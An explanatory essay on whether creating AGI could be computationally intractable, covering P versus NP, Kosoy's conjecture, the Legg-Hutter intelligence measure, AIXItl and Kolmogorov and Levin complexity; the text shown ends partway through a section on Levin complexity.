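# Could creating artificial general intelligence be computationally intractable?

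## What would it mean for creating AGI to be computationally intractable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer program that performs about as well as humans, or better, across a very wide range of tasks. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. Some researchers have used the theory to argue that nobody will create AGI, because finding the right program is a search problem too hard for any feasible amount of computation. Their claim could be true even if such a program exists and would run quickly on ordinary hardware.

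A problem is computationally intractable if some algorithm can solve it in principle, but none can solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The argument that creating AGI is intractable in this sense has two main forms. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, conjectured in the essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* that the time it takes to design an AGI grows exponentially with the length of its program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) presented the Ingenia theorem, according to which learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

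### Running a program and finding it

People who doubt that AGI is possible may have different obstacles in mind. Perhaps no program could do what a human mind does. Perhaps one could, but it would run too slowly to be useful. Or perhaps a fast enough program exists, but nobody can find it.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no program could match a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*. They start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system of formal rules strong enough to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose hold that human mathematicians can see that the rules are consistent, so no machine that follows fixed rules can reproduce what they do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) summarises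 the usual replies. First, a computer need not work inside a system that anyone knows to be sound, and if it may make occasional mistakes, as people do, the theorem no longer applies. Second, people can be wrong about consistency, as the logician Gottlob Frege was about a formal system of his own. Third, a programmer can easily make a machine print "this system is consistent" and defend the statement under questioning. Critics then have to object that the machine does not really understand the statement, which is no longer an objection about what the machine can do.

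More generally, no theorem about uncomputability can rule out a machine that converses as a person does. Aaronson supposes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them concludes that the other has a mind. In principle, a finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with the reply that a particular person would give next, and a program could converse by looking up the replies. The table would be useless in practice because it would have something like 2 to the power 10²⁰ rows, too many to fit in the observable universe.

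The size of the table raises the question of whether any AGI would need vast resources to run. Aaronson speculates that every program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation, may need time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, though he sees no compelling evidence for this. Anyone who regards the brain as a physical machine has a good reason to reject the idea, since a brain can pass the test with roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Kosoy concedes that humans are general intelligences and that presumably no part of the human brain solves the problems that complexity theorists consider hopeless.

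An efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find, a suggestion Aaronson credits in a footnote to the mathematician Gil Kalai. A computer could then easily simulate a human brain, but humans might never be able to write the program. The brain's existence doesn't directly refute this, because it shows only that a finished intelligence can run. But anyone who thinks the search is hopeless has to explain how the brain came about.

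### How running time grows

A small logical formula is enough to show how a solution can be easy to use and hard to find. Take three statements, A, B and C, each either true or false, and three conditions on them:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets all the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, practical versions arise in scheduling conference sessions and in checking whether the specifications for a circuit board are consistent. The most direct method is brute force, which here means testing all eight combinations of A, B and C. Two of them work. Either A and C are true and B is false, or B is true and A and C are false.

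Testing a single combination takes one pass through the formula, which is fast even for much longer formulas. But each new variable doubles the number of combinations, so a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ of them. By contrast, schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² steps. Here is how long 2ⁿ steps and n² steps take on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
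|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 300 | 90,000 | 90 microseconds | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Better hardware barely helps with the right-hand side of the table. With a computer a thousand times faster, the n² method can handle inputs about 32 times as large in the same time, but brute force can handle only ten more variables.

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, bounds its running time, and they call exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, inefficient. Some algorithms fall in between, such as the fastest known method for splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors. It takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial. The boundary at polynomial time is a convention, but it stays the same across ordinary models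 of a computer, because they can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. It also ensures that an efficient program that calls another efficient program remains efficient. But the convention counts even an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient, although nobody could run it.

Calling a problem intractable is a claim about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so the slowness of brute force doesn't prove it by itself. In 1965 Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem of pairing things off that might have seemed to require searching through all the pairings. Mathematicians had studied how to recognise prime numbers since long before there were computers, but a polynomial-time test was published only in 2004. But for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short tour of n cities, the known improvement is more limited.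 The obvious method tries up to n! tours, and in 1962 Richard Bellman reduced this to about 2ⁿ × n² steps, which is far fewer but still exponential.

### P, NP and the search for a solution

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", as people often assume. SAT is in NP because checking a combination of truth values takes one pass through the formula. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a glance to check.

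Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is the most famous open question in complexity theory. If they were the same, a computer could efficiently find solutions to any problem whose solutions it could efficiently check. Almost all complexity theorists find this implausible enough to work on the assumption that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it.

Theorists usually define these classes in terms of decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a formula is satisfiable. Creating an AGI is a search problem, because the answer has to be the program itself. For SAT the difference matters little, because yes-or-no answers are enough to find a solution. Suppose a fast oracle answers whether any given formula is satisfiable. We ask whether the formula above is satisfiable with A true, and the answer is yes. We then ask whether it is satisfiable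 with both A and B true, and the answer is no, so we make B false. Finally, we ask whether it is satisfiable with A true, B false and C true, and the answer is yes. These three questions give a complete solution, and a satisfiable formula with n variables would take n questions.

In other cases, the decision problem is trivial but the search problem is still hard. Aaronson gives an example from economics. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has at least one, so the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Yet Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding an equilibrium is about as hard as a problem with a guaranteed solution can be. Designing AGI resembles this problem more than it resembles SAT. Anyone who accepts that the brain is a kind of computer already believes that a suitable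 program exists, and the whole difficulty is finding it.

It is also uncertain whether designing an AGI is an NP problem. That would require a fast and reliable test of whether a given program is generally intelligent, and one cannot assume that an AGI is as easy to recognise as a satisfying combination of truth values. Aaronson raises the same doubt about art. If no efficient algorithm can recognise a great poem, then writing one is not an NP problem. A problem outside NP can still be hard, and may well be harder.

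### Reductions and NP-hardness

Since nobody can prove that SAT is intractable, complexity theorists mostly prove that one problem is at least as hard as another. They do this with a reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another that lets any efficient solution of the second also solve the first efficiently. For example, the formula above can be translated into arithmetic. Each variable becomes a number a, b or c that must be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The condition "A or B" becomes a + b ≥ 1, "not A or C" becomes (1 − a) + c ≥ 1, and "not B or not C" becomes (1 − b) + (1 − c) ≥ 1. These inequalities have a solution in 0s and 1s exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same translation works for every formula, so a fast method for integer programming, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of such constraints, would also be a fast method for SAT.

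The direction of the translation is easy to get wrong. Translating SAT into integer programming shows that integer programming is at least as hard as SAT. Similarly, showing that AGI design is hard would require translating a problem already thought to be hard into AGI design. Translating AGI design into SAT would only show how to build an AGI given a SAT solver that was fast on every instance.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. The idea is to write one large formula that describes, step by step, the procedure for checking solutions to the given problem. The variables represent the proposed solution and the state of the machine running the procedure at each step, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when some proposed solution passes the check. A problem to which every NP problem reduces is NP-hard, and if it also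 belongs to NP it is NP-complete. SAT, integer programming and the travelling salesman problem are all NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for any of them would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP, so a proof of NP-hardness counts as strong evidence of intractability, assuming P ≠ NP.

### Worst cases, typical cases and infinite families

Running time is usually measured by the worst case, which is the largest number of steps an algorithm takes on any input of size n. A problem can be hard in this sense even if most of its instances, or all those that anyone cares about, are easy. For example, the small formula above is easy because each of its conditions mentions only two variables. Formulas of this kind make up the problem 2-SAT, which can be solved without brute force. Suppose A is true. The second condition then forces C to be true, and the third forces B to be false. If these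 forced choices had conflicted, we would have gone back and started with A false. This method solves every 2-SAT formula in polynomial time. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the NP-completeness of SAT does not show that a specific instance of SAT is hard.

Average-case hardness is a stronger property. A problem is hard on average if typical inputs are hard, where "typical" is defined relative to a specified probability distribution over inputs. Modern cryptography depends on such problems, because a code is not secure if it is hard to break only in rare cases. Aaronson reports that almost all complexity theorists believe some NP problems are hard on average. For a few problems, such as computing discrete logarithms, theorists have proved that random inputs are as hard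 as the hardest ones. Whether this is true of any NP-complete problem is an open question.

All of these notions describe how difficulty grows over an infinite family of inputs, so they don't apply to a single input. A program that just prints "A true, B false, C true" solves the three-variable formula as fast as any program can. A similar program exists for every satisfiable formula, however long, even if nobody knows which program it is. For the same reason, complexity theorists have to generalise chess to a board of n × n squares to analyse it, and their proofs about that family imply nothing definite about the ordinary board, where n = 8.

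Any claim that AGI design is intractable faces a difficulty, because there appears to be only one target, a program about as capable as a human. If such a program exists, then so does a short routine that prints it, so the problem is not intractable in the strict sense. To apply the theory, one has to treat the target as part of a family of ever larger problems and say what n measures. Kosoy uses the length of the program the designer is looking for. Van Rooij and colleagues use the size of the situations the learned program has to respond to. Aaronson, speculating about the Turing test, uses the length of the conversation, but he doubts whether it makes sense to extend the test indefinitely, because human conversational capacity is finite.

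Even with a well-chosen family of problems, exponential growth in the long run does not determine how hard the problem is at the size that matters. When a reader raised this point in the comments on her essay, Kosoy agreed that designing AGI might be exponentially hard in general while human-level AGI remained achievable with practical resources.

### A taxonomy of sceptical arguments

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against the prospects of language models by the kind of computational limit they invoke. The models in question generate text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far, and the ability at issue is "human-level language generation". That is narrower than AGI as defined above, and Guerzhoy admits that it is hard to make precise. One candidate is that human judges, experts included, cannot tell the model's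 language from a person's in any context. His categories are these:

| Category | What the sceptic claims |
|---|---|
| 1. Uncomputable | No Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can generate language at human level, so no language model can. |
| 2. Intractable | A Turing machine could do it, but only at an infeasible computational cost. |
| 3. Unlearnable | An efficient program could do it, but language models cannot learn to do it from a feasible amount of data. |
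| 4. Not representable | Language models lack the capacity to represent what the task requires. |
| 5. Category error | Human-level language generation is not a computational process in the first place. |

Guerzhoy divides categories 1 and 2 further, according to whether the sceptic asserts the limit outright (1a, 2a), which calls for a proof, or only conjectures that it may exist (1b, 2b). He places Penrose's argument from Gödel in 1a, though he remarks that it is often a category 5 argument in disguise. He places the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument in 2b. Fodor held that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is intractable in general. The frame problem is roughly that of working out what an event changes and what it leaves as it was. Fodor did not claim that humans always solve it exactly, so the conclusion that machines cannot match them is only a possibility.

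Guerzhoy finds that many arguments that seem to be about what a model can compute or represent are actually about what it can learn. Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world is one example. Sufficiently large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, presumably including world models, so the open question is whether training on text will produce one. Guerzhoy also finds that even the arguments precise enough to state mathematically are far from being proved. Those in categories 2 and 3 rely, explicitly or implicitly, on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

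Guerzhoy treats the Ingenia theorem as the main example of category 3, and it fits well but not perfectly. He defines the category in terms of feasible amounts of data, whereas van Rooij and colleagues make a claim about computing time. They claim that even if samples of human behaviour are freely available, finding a program that accounts for them would take too long.

Kosoy's conjecture is harder to place. It comes closest to category 3, since learning is one way to search for a program. It does not belong in category 2, because she accepts that an AGI could run efficiently. The conjecture covers any procedure that takes a measure of intelligence and looks for a program with a high score, whether the procedure is machine learning, deliberate engineering or natural selection. It is not limited to language models or to designers who work from examples of human behaviour. If true, it would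 rule out far more than any argument in Guerzhoy's third category, so it is also harder to support.

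## Why think that designing an AGI takes time exponential in the length of its program?

Kosoy, who by 2025 was leading AI alignment research and studying for a doctorate at the Technion, wrote *Computation complexity of AGI design* under the pseudonym Squark. She posted it on the forum LessWrong, where readers were discussing it by 3 February 2015. One reader pointed her to *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, an earlier post that considered whether maximising human values might be NP-hard. She replied that her own claim was that finding the right program in the space of all possible programs may be intractable. Pursuing human values can't be the intractable task, she argued, because people already do it reasonably well.

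Kosoy treats designing an AGI as an optimisation problem. If some measure scores every program for intelligence, then the task is to find a program with a high score. She conjectures that the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the program. She thinks there is "a significant probability" that creating AGI from scratch is intractable, but she told one reader that a definite answer would take much more work than the "handwaving" in her essay.

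### The Legg-Hutter measure

She starts from the measure in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. An agent that keeps count of the results can do better if the coins are biased.

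They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

The terms have these meanings:

- μ is an environment, in the form of a computable rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all such environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1. This condition keeps the totals finite and saves having to choose a rate at which future rewards lose value.
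- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 in both scores about 0.08. An agent that expects 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.03. The formula therefore favours breadth. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

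The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This disagreement affects the design problem because different weights can rank programs differently, which gives the designer a different target. Even with the original weights, K depends somewhat on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can alter the relative intelligence of two agents.

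A designer also needs a way to find a program's score. No algorithm computes K, so Υ is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. A computer can produce better and better estimates, but it can't calculate how close they are to the true value.

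### Scoring programs that have to run on a computer

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. In every cycle, it considers all the environments that might have produced its history, weights them by simplicity, works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can implement it. The formula has no term for the time an agent takes to choose its actions, so it doesn't yet cover the problem of designing a program that is both fast and intelligent.

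Kosoy discussed this defect in an earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, and adopted a remedy from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. It uses a fixed computer that has to output an action every cycle, and scores each program by how the computer behaves when running it. Finding the most intelligent program of at most n bits is then already a design problem with a definite size, though Kosoy thought that the best program was in general uncomputable.

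She also objected that the agent in the Legg-Hutter set-up stands outside its environment, so nothing that happens there, such as an anvil falling on the computer, can damage it. She argued that measuring intelligence with the Legg-Hutter sum may also be infeasible, because there is no limit on how long its environments may take to simulate. Natural selection had limited computing resources, so if it produced intelligence, limited resources must be enough to measure it.

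Kosoy's own measure draws on updateless decision theory, which says that an agent should follow the rule that would have been best to adopt in advance, considering all the worlds it might find itself in, rather than choose the best action given what it has observed. She applies this idea to the agent's creation by treating the choice of its program as a decision made by whatever process creates it, whether a programmer or evolution. The program's score is the expected value of that decision across possible physical universes, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The agent's hardware is part of the universe. In the discussion of her 2015 essay, Kosoy said that this definition of what the designer should maximise would become truly rigorous only "once we solve logical uncertainty".

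Whether designing an AGI resembles an NP problem depends on whether a computer can quickly score a program's intelligence. In the earlier post, Kosoy wrote that the correct measure might be efficient to compute even if no feasible computation could produce an agent with a human-like score. But she admitted that the measure she proposed there did not solve the problem of verifying intelligence with limited resources.

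### No magic wand

Kosoy gives three reasons for suspecting a link between AGI and NP-completeness. One, which she calls vague but compelling, concerns problems that are the hardest in their class, as SAT is in NP. The halting problem, determining whether a given program ever stops, plays a similar role in the theory of what computers can do with unlimited time. A program that solved it could also tell whether any mathematical statement has a proof, by determining whether a search for one would ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no such program exists. Kosoy senses a general principle that no "magic wand" can solve all problems. An AGI looks to her like a magic wand because people could give it any problem.

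These results are about running programs. Turing's theorem shows that no program solves the halting problem, and if P ≠ NP then no fast program solves SAT. Neither involves a fast program that exists but is hard to find. Applied directly to AGI, the argument would wrongly rule out the human brain too. One commenter objected that humans are not magic wands, and it is true that people can take on any problem but can't solve all of them. Kosoy replied that her claim was quantitative, since agents have different degrees of intelligence and the difficulty of producing one grows very fast with the degree.

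We can derive a claim about design from this reply. Suppose a designer could quickly produce, for every n, an agent that quickly solves all satisfiability (SAT) formulas with n variables. Designing the agent and then giving it the formula would be a fast method for solving SAT, so if P ≠ NP, no such designer exists. But the obstacle may be that no such agents exist, rather than that they are hard to find. The reasoning also doesn't apply to an agent that, like a person, can't solve large formulas.

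Kosoy also appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which she took to mean that no single algorithm proves all provable theorems. Two commenters pointed out that a simple procedure does this: it checks all possible proofs one after another and eventually reaches a proof of every provable statement. If a statement has no proof, the procedure never stops, so it can't report that there is none. Kosoy explained that by "algorithm" she meant a program that halts on every input. With that definition her statement is true, but it is more about undecidability, the limit that Turing found, than about incompleteness. Another commenter argued that Gödel's theorem has no bearing on how hard it is to find something we know exists. Kosoy answered that the theorem was "just a suggestive analogy" and that she was not calling human-level intelligence impossible, only designing it from scratch.

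### The cost of weighing every hypothesis

A more technical argument concerns Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts the next item in a sequence by adding up the predictions of every program that would have printed the sequence so far, with more weight given to shorter programs. AIXI uses this method to learn about its environment. The method is uncomputable because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them.

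The predictor becomes computable if each program may run for at most T steps. But in T steps a computer can read at most about T bits of a program, so there are about 2^T different programs to try, and running them all takes up to about T × 2^T steps. When T is 50, this is about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, or almost two years at a billion steps a second, and the predictor would still miss every pattern that takes more than 50 steps to compute.

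Whether some short program prints the data within T steps and then predicts a 1 is an NP question, since anyone who has the program can check it by running it. An NP oracle, a device that instantly answers any question in NP, could therefore answer it. Getting a probability also requires adding up the weights of all the programs that fit, which is a counting problem. Kosoy notes that an NP oracle makes the calculation tractable under certain assumptions about how accurate the probabilities have to be.

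This argument, too, concerns running an agent, not designing one. A programmer can easily write a time-limited Solomonoff predictor, because the program only has to list other programs, run them and add up the results, but each prediction takes exponential time. The argument also doesn't show that induction is hard. If an NP oracle makes induction tractable, then induction is not much harder than the problems in NP. Showing that it is at least as hard would require reducing SAT or a similar problem to induction.

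It still bears somewhat on design, because induction of this kind is itself a search through programs for one that does well, and the two searches might be hard for the same reason. But an AGI may not have to do anything like Solomonoff induction, and one commenter saw no sign that the brain does. Kosoy replied that people are good at noticing patterns they can state in language or logic, for example that all the numbers in a sequence are prime or all the shapes in a collection are convex. She thought only something akin to Solomonoff induction could model this. A critic in the thread answered that ordinary statistical learning methods can find such patterns without it and seem closer to what the brain does.

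### Uncertainty about logic

Kosoy's remaining argument, a single sentence in her essay, is about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who knows all the rules of arithmetic may still be unsure whether a given 300-digit number has a prime factor that ends in 7. Kosoy says many people suspect that an AGI needs a good way to handle such uncertainty, and she sees a compelling relation between logical uncertainty and P versus NP.

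She doesn't spell out the relation, but she presumably means that if P were equal to NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any statement that has a reasonably short one, which would remove much logical uncertainty. If P ≠ NP, on this reading, even an ideally designed agent often has to bet on statements whose proofs it can't find in time.

That is a reason why a fast agent has to guess. It would also be a reason why such an agent is hard to design if good methods of guessing were hard to find, but Kosoy gives no argument that they are. The same step is missing from her other two arguments. In all three, she identifies hard problems that an ideal agent would solve, accepts that a real AGI does not solve them exactly, and conjectures that it is also hard to find a program that works without solving them. Theorists usually support such a claim with a reduction from a problem they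 already believe to be hard, and she doesn't offer one.

### Hutter's search through all programs

An exponential in program length does appear in a theorem that predates Kosoy's essay. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), designed a computable relative of AIXI, usually called AIXItl. One chooses a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per cycle and a maximum proof length m. The algorithm then works as follows:

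1. Generate every string of m bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates the reward it will earn.
2. Take the programs that these proofs are about and discard any longer than l bits. Cut off any program that runs for more than t steps in a cycle, and count its estimate as zero.
3. Run every remaining program on the history so far. Each outputs an action and an estimate of future reward.
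4. Carry out the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

Hutter needs the proofs because otherwise a useless program could win every vote by printing an enormous estimate. He showed that, by a measure based on these estimates, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits on length, time and proof. If a human-level program of l bits exists and can justify its choices in this way, AIXItl will match it.

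The algorithm takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle. There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, and the algorithm has no information about which are good, so it may have to run each one for t steps. It does this again in each cycle, because a program that did badly before may have the best suggestion now. Hutter compared the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. Generating the proofs at the start takes roughly another m × 2^m steps, and Hutter expected m to be much larger than l.

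AIXItl illustrates the difference between running a good program and finding one. Its program is very short, growing only with the logarithm of l, t and m, and Hutter has already described it. In that sense he has solved the design problem, but only by moving the search for a good program into the running time. Kosoy's definition excludes this because she requires an AGI to run efficiently. When a commenter claimed that AIXItl was provably smarter than the human brain, she called that true only in a "ridiculous sense", since it would run slower by a factor of 2 to the power of the length of a program that emulates the brain. The commenter disputed the factor, but it is the one in Hutter's theorem.

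The theorem gives only an upper limit on the computation needed. An exponential search is enough to match any program of l bits that satisfies the conditions, but a cleverer search might need far less. Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would almost certainly be very difficult. One could try to choose the candidate programs more intelligently, but he observed that this seemed only to move the problem of AI to a different level. Kosoy's view is similar, and neither of them gave a proof.

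Another commenter argued that trying everything is the best strategy only for someone who knows nothing about the problem and learns nothing from failed attempts. A designer can build knowledge of the real world's many regularities into an agent. Even the second law of thermodynamics helps, because it implies that efficiency and competition for resources will matter. Kosoy could accept this and still argue that such knowledge doesn't shorten the search enough. But her conjecture would then be about well-informed designers, and the amount of computation AIXItl needs isn't evidence about them.

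### A precise version of the conjecture

Kosoy never wrote the conjecture down as a formal problem. One way to do so is to fix a programming language and an intelligence measure and define the AGI design problem like this:

- Input: a program length n, a time limit t per cycle and a score threshold s.
- Output: a program of at most n bits that chooses each action within t steps and scores at least s, or a report that there is none.

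The conjecture would then be that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for this problem takes at least 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, even when t grows only polynomially with n.

The threshold has to rise with n. If it stayed the same, the first program to reach it would also be a correct answer for every larger n, and the designer could output it again. Requiring 90 per cent of the best score possible at each length has the same problem. Legg-Hutter scores have an upper limit, so if programs can approach some highest score, a single program already reaches 90 per cent of it. The problem can stay hard only if the required score gets closer and closer to the best possible as n grows.

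To prove NP-hardness by reducing SAT to AGI design, one would also have to turn every formula into an instance of the design problem, but an instance here consists of just three numbers. The natural solution is to make the measure part of the input, so that the designer receives a description of the environments that count. One commenter said that what matters for AGI is difficulty on "natural" distributions of problems, which theorists understand poorly. Kosoy pointed to an existing theory of average-case completeness, but to apply it she would have to say which measures or environments a designer typically faces.

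The conjecture is about every algorithm, but the running time of brute force is easy to calculate. The table assumes, very generously, that a computer can score a candidate program in a single step.

| Program length | Same length in text | Candidates | Time at 10⁹ a second | Time at 10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 13 characters | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years | 40,000 years |
| 300 bits | 38 characters | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years | 6 × 10⁶⁴ years |
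| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years | 3 × 10²⁷⁵ years |

These figures would be the same for a word processor, which people do manage to write. A reader of *Computation complexity of AGI design* made a similar point about chess programs and object recognition, and asked what made AGI different. Kosoy answered that narrow systems don't approximate Solomonoff induction, reason about logical uncertainty or solve problems of every kind. This difference in what the finished programs do doesn't explain why programmers can avoid a blind search when writing narrow systems but not when writing an AGI.

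The minimum design time also depends on the constant c. If c were 1/100, designing a 1,000-bit program would take at least 2¹⁰ steps, or about a thousand, while a 10,000-bit program would take at least 2¹⁰⁰. We would therefore need to know both c and the program's length to tell whether a particular AGI was out of reach.

### Codes that no agent can break

A commenter used an example from cryptography to criticize the measure itself. A stream cipher is a short program that turns a secret key into a long stream of bits that look random. The cipher and key together are small, so the stream has low Kolmogorov complexity. It also has low Levin complexity, which takes running time into account. A measure based on either treats the stream as simple, which suggests that a smart AI should be able to predict it. But predicting it efficiently without the key would mean breaking the cipher, and cryptographers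 assume that breaking a strong cipher is infeasible. The commenter suspected that AGI theory had produced no practical algorithms because its definitions classed very hard problems as easy.

Kosoy replied that intelligence is relative, so problems that no agent can solve don't affect how agents compare. The commenter answered that an agent guaranteed to do well across a set of problems that includes intractable ones would need impractical resources, and that a better theory might exclude those problems. Kosoy said she was comparing scores and did not need guarantees. She likened the measure to an exam with a time limit for each question. Nobody gets marks for questions that are impossible in the time allowed, so the ranking depends on the others.

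Her analogy works as a defence of the ranking, but it weakens her argument from Solomonoff induction. If no feasible agent can earn marks on the intractable tasks, a designer can ignore them, so their difficulty is no reason to think that design is difficult. The difficulty of design depends on how hard it is to find programs that do well on the other tasks.

The cipher also illustrates the conjecture. Suppose the key never changes. A program with the key built in is short and fast and predicts every bit, but finding that program from the stream alone means breaking the cipher. Designing an AGI would be similarly hard if general intelligence depended on a component as hard to guess as a key. Kosoy suspects that the human brain has a component of roughly this kind, but she has no direct evidence.

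### The best program and a good one

Other commenters objected that nobody needs the most intelligent program of a given length. For many NP-hard optimisation problems, fast methods find good solutions even though they can't reliably find the best one. One commenter concluded that we would learn nothing about the difficulty of reaching human level even from a proof that the optimisation is NP-hard. Kosoy had conceded in the essay that the best program isn't necessary, and she mostly agreed with the commenter. She objected only to the word "nothing", because such a proof would make her think it more likely that designing AGI is infeasible.

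How much more likely depends on how close human intelligence is to the best that a program of that length can achieve. A human-level score is a fixed target, and the formal problem gets hard only near the maximum. Kosoy guessed that a program's intelligence is related to its Levin complexity, which is roughly the length of a program that generates it plus the logarithm of the time that program takes. She said that proving such a relation and estimating human intelligence on the same scale would give a more definite answer.

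## What does Levin complexity measure, and is it the difficulty of building an AGI?

Levin complexity, written Kt, combines the length of the program that outputs a string of bits with the time the program takes. An AGI's code is a string of bits, so it has a Levin complexity. Kosoy hypothesized that this number is large for any AGI, and took that to imply that producing one is intractable. The implication holds only if the designer starts with far less information than the AGI's code requires.

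### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }.

U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes U output x and then halt, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) gives the example of a 64-bit string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". Choosing a different computer as U changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

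Most strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs of under n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. It is also hard to be sure that a given string is incompressible, because K is uncomputable.

K does not depend on how long a program runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level without human data. Its training started from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and produced a large neural network. The network has a low K because a short program can repeat the training, however long that takes.

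### Adding the running time

Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, added the logarithm of the running time. In base 2, the definition is

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

One more bit of length therefore adds as much as doubling the running time. A 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps and a 105-bit program that takes 32 steps both come to 110.

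The table compares three strings of 10,000 bits each. The third is the only solution to a hard satisfiability (SAT) formula with 10,000 variables. A short rule generates the formula, so someone who knows the rule can write the formula out but still has to solve it to find the string. The program lengths of 100 and 1,000 bits are illustrative.

| String | K | Cheapest known way to produce it | Kt |
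|---|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated 5,000 times | about 100 | Run a 100-bit loop for about 10,000 steps | about 113 |
| 10,000 coin tosses | about 10,000 | Print the string bit by bit | about 10,013 |
| Solution to the SAT formula | at most about 1,000 | Print the string bit by bit | about 10,013, if there is no fast way to solve the formula |

A 1,000-bit program can find the third string by brute force, but it may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which adds 10,000 to the 1,000 for its length. Printing the solution gives a slightly lower total. A fast algorithm for SAT would bring Kt down to little more than 1,000, so the last entry depends on the unproved assumption that no such algorithm exists.

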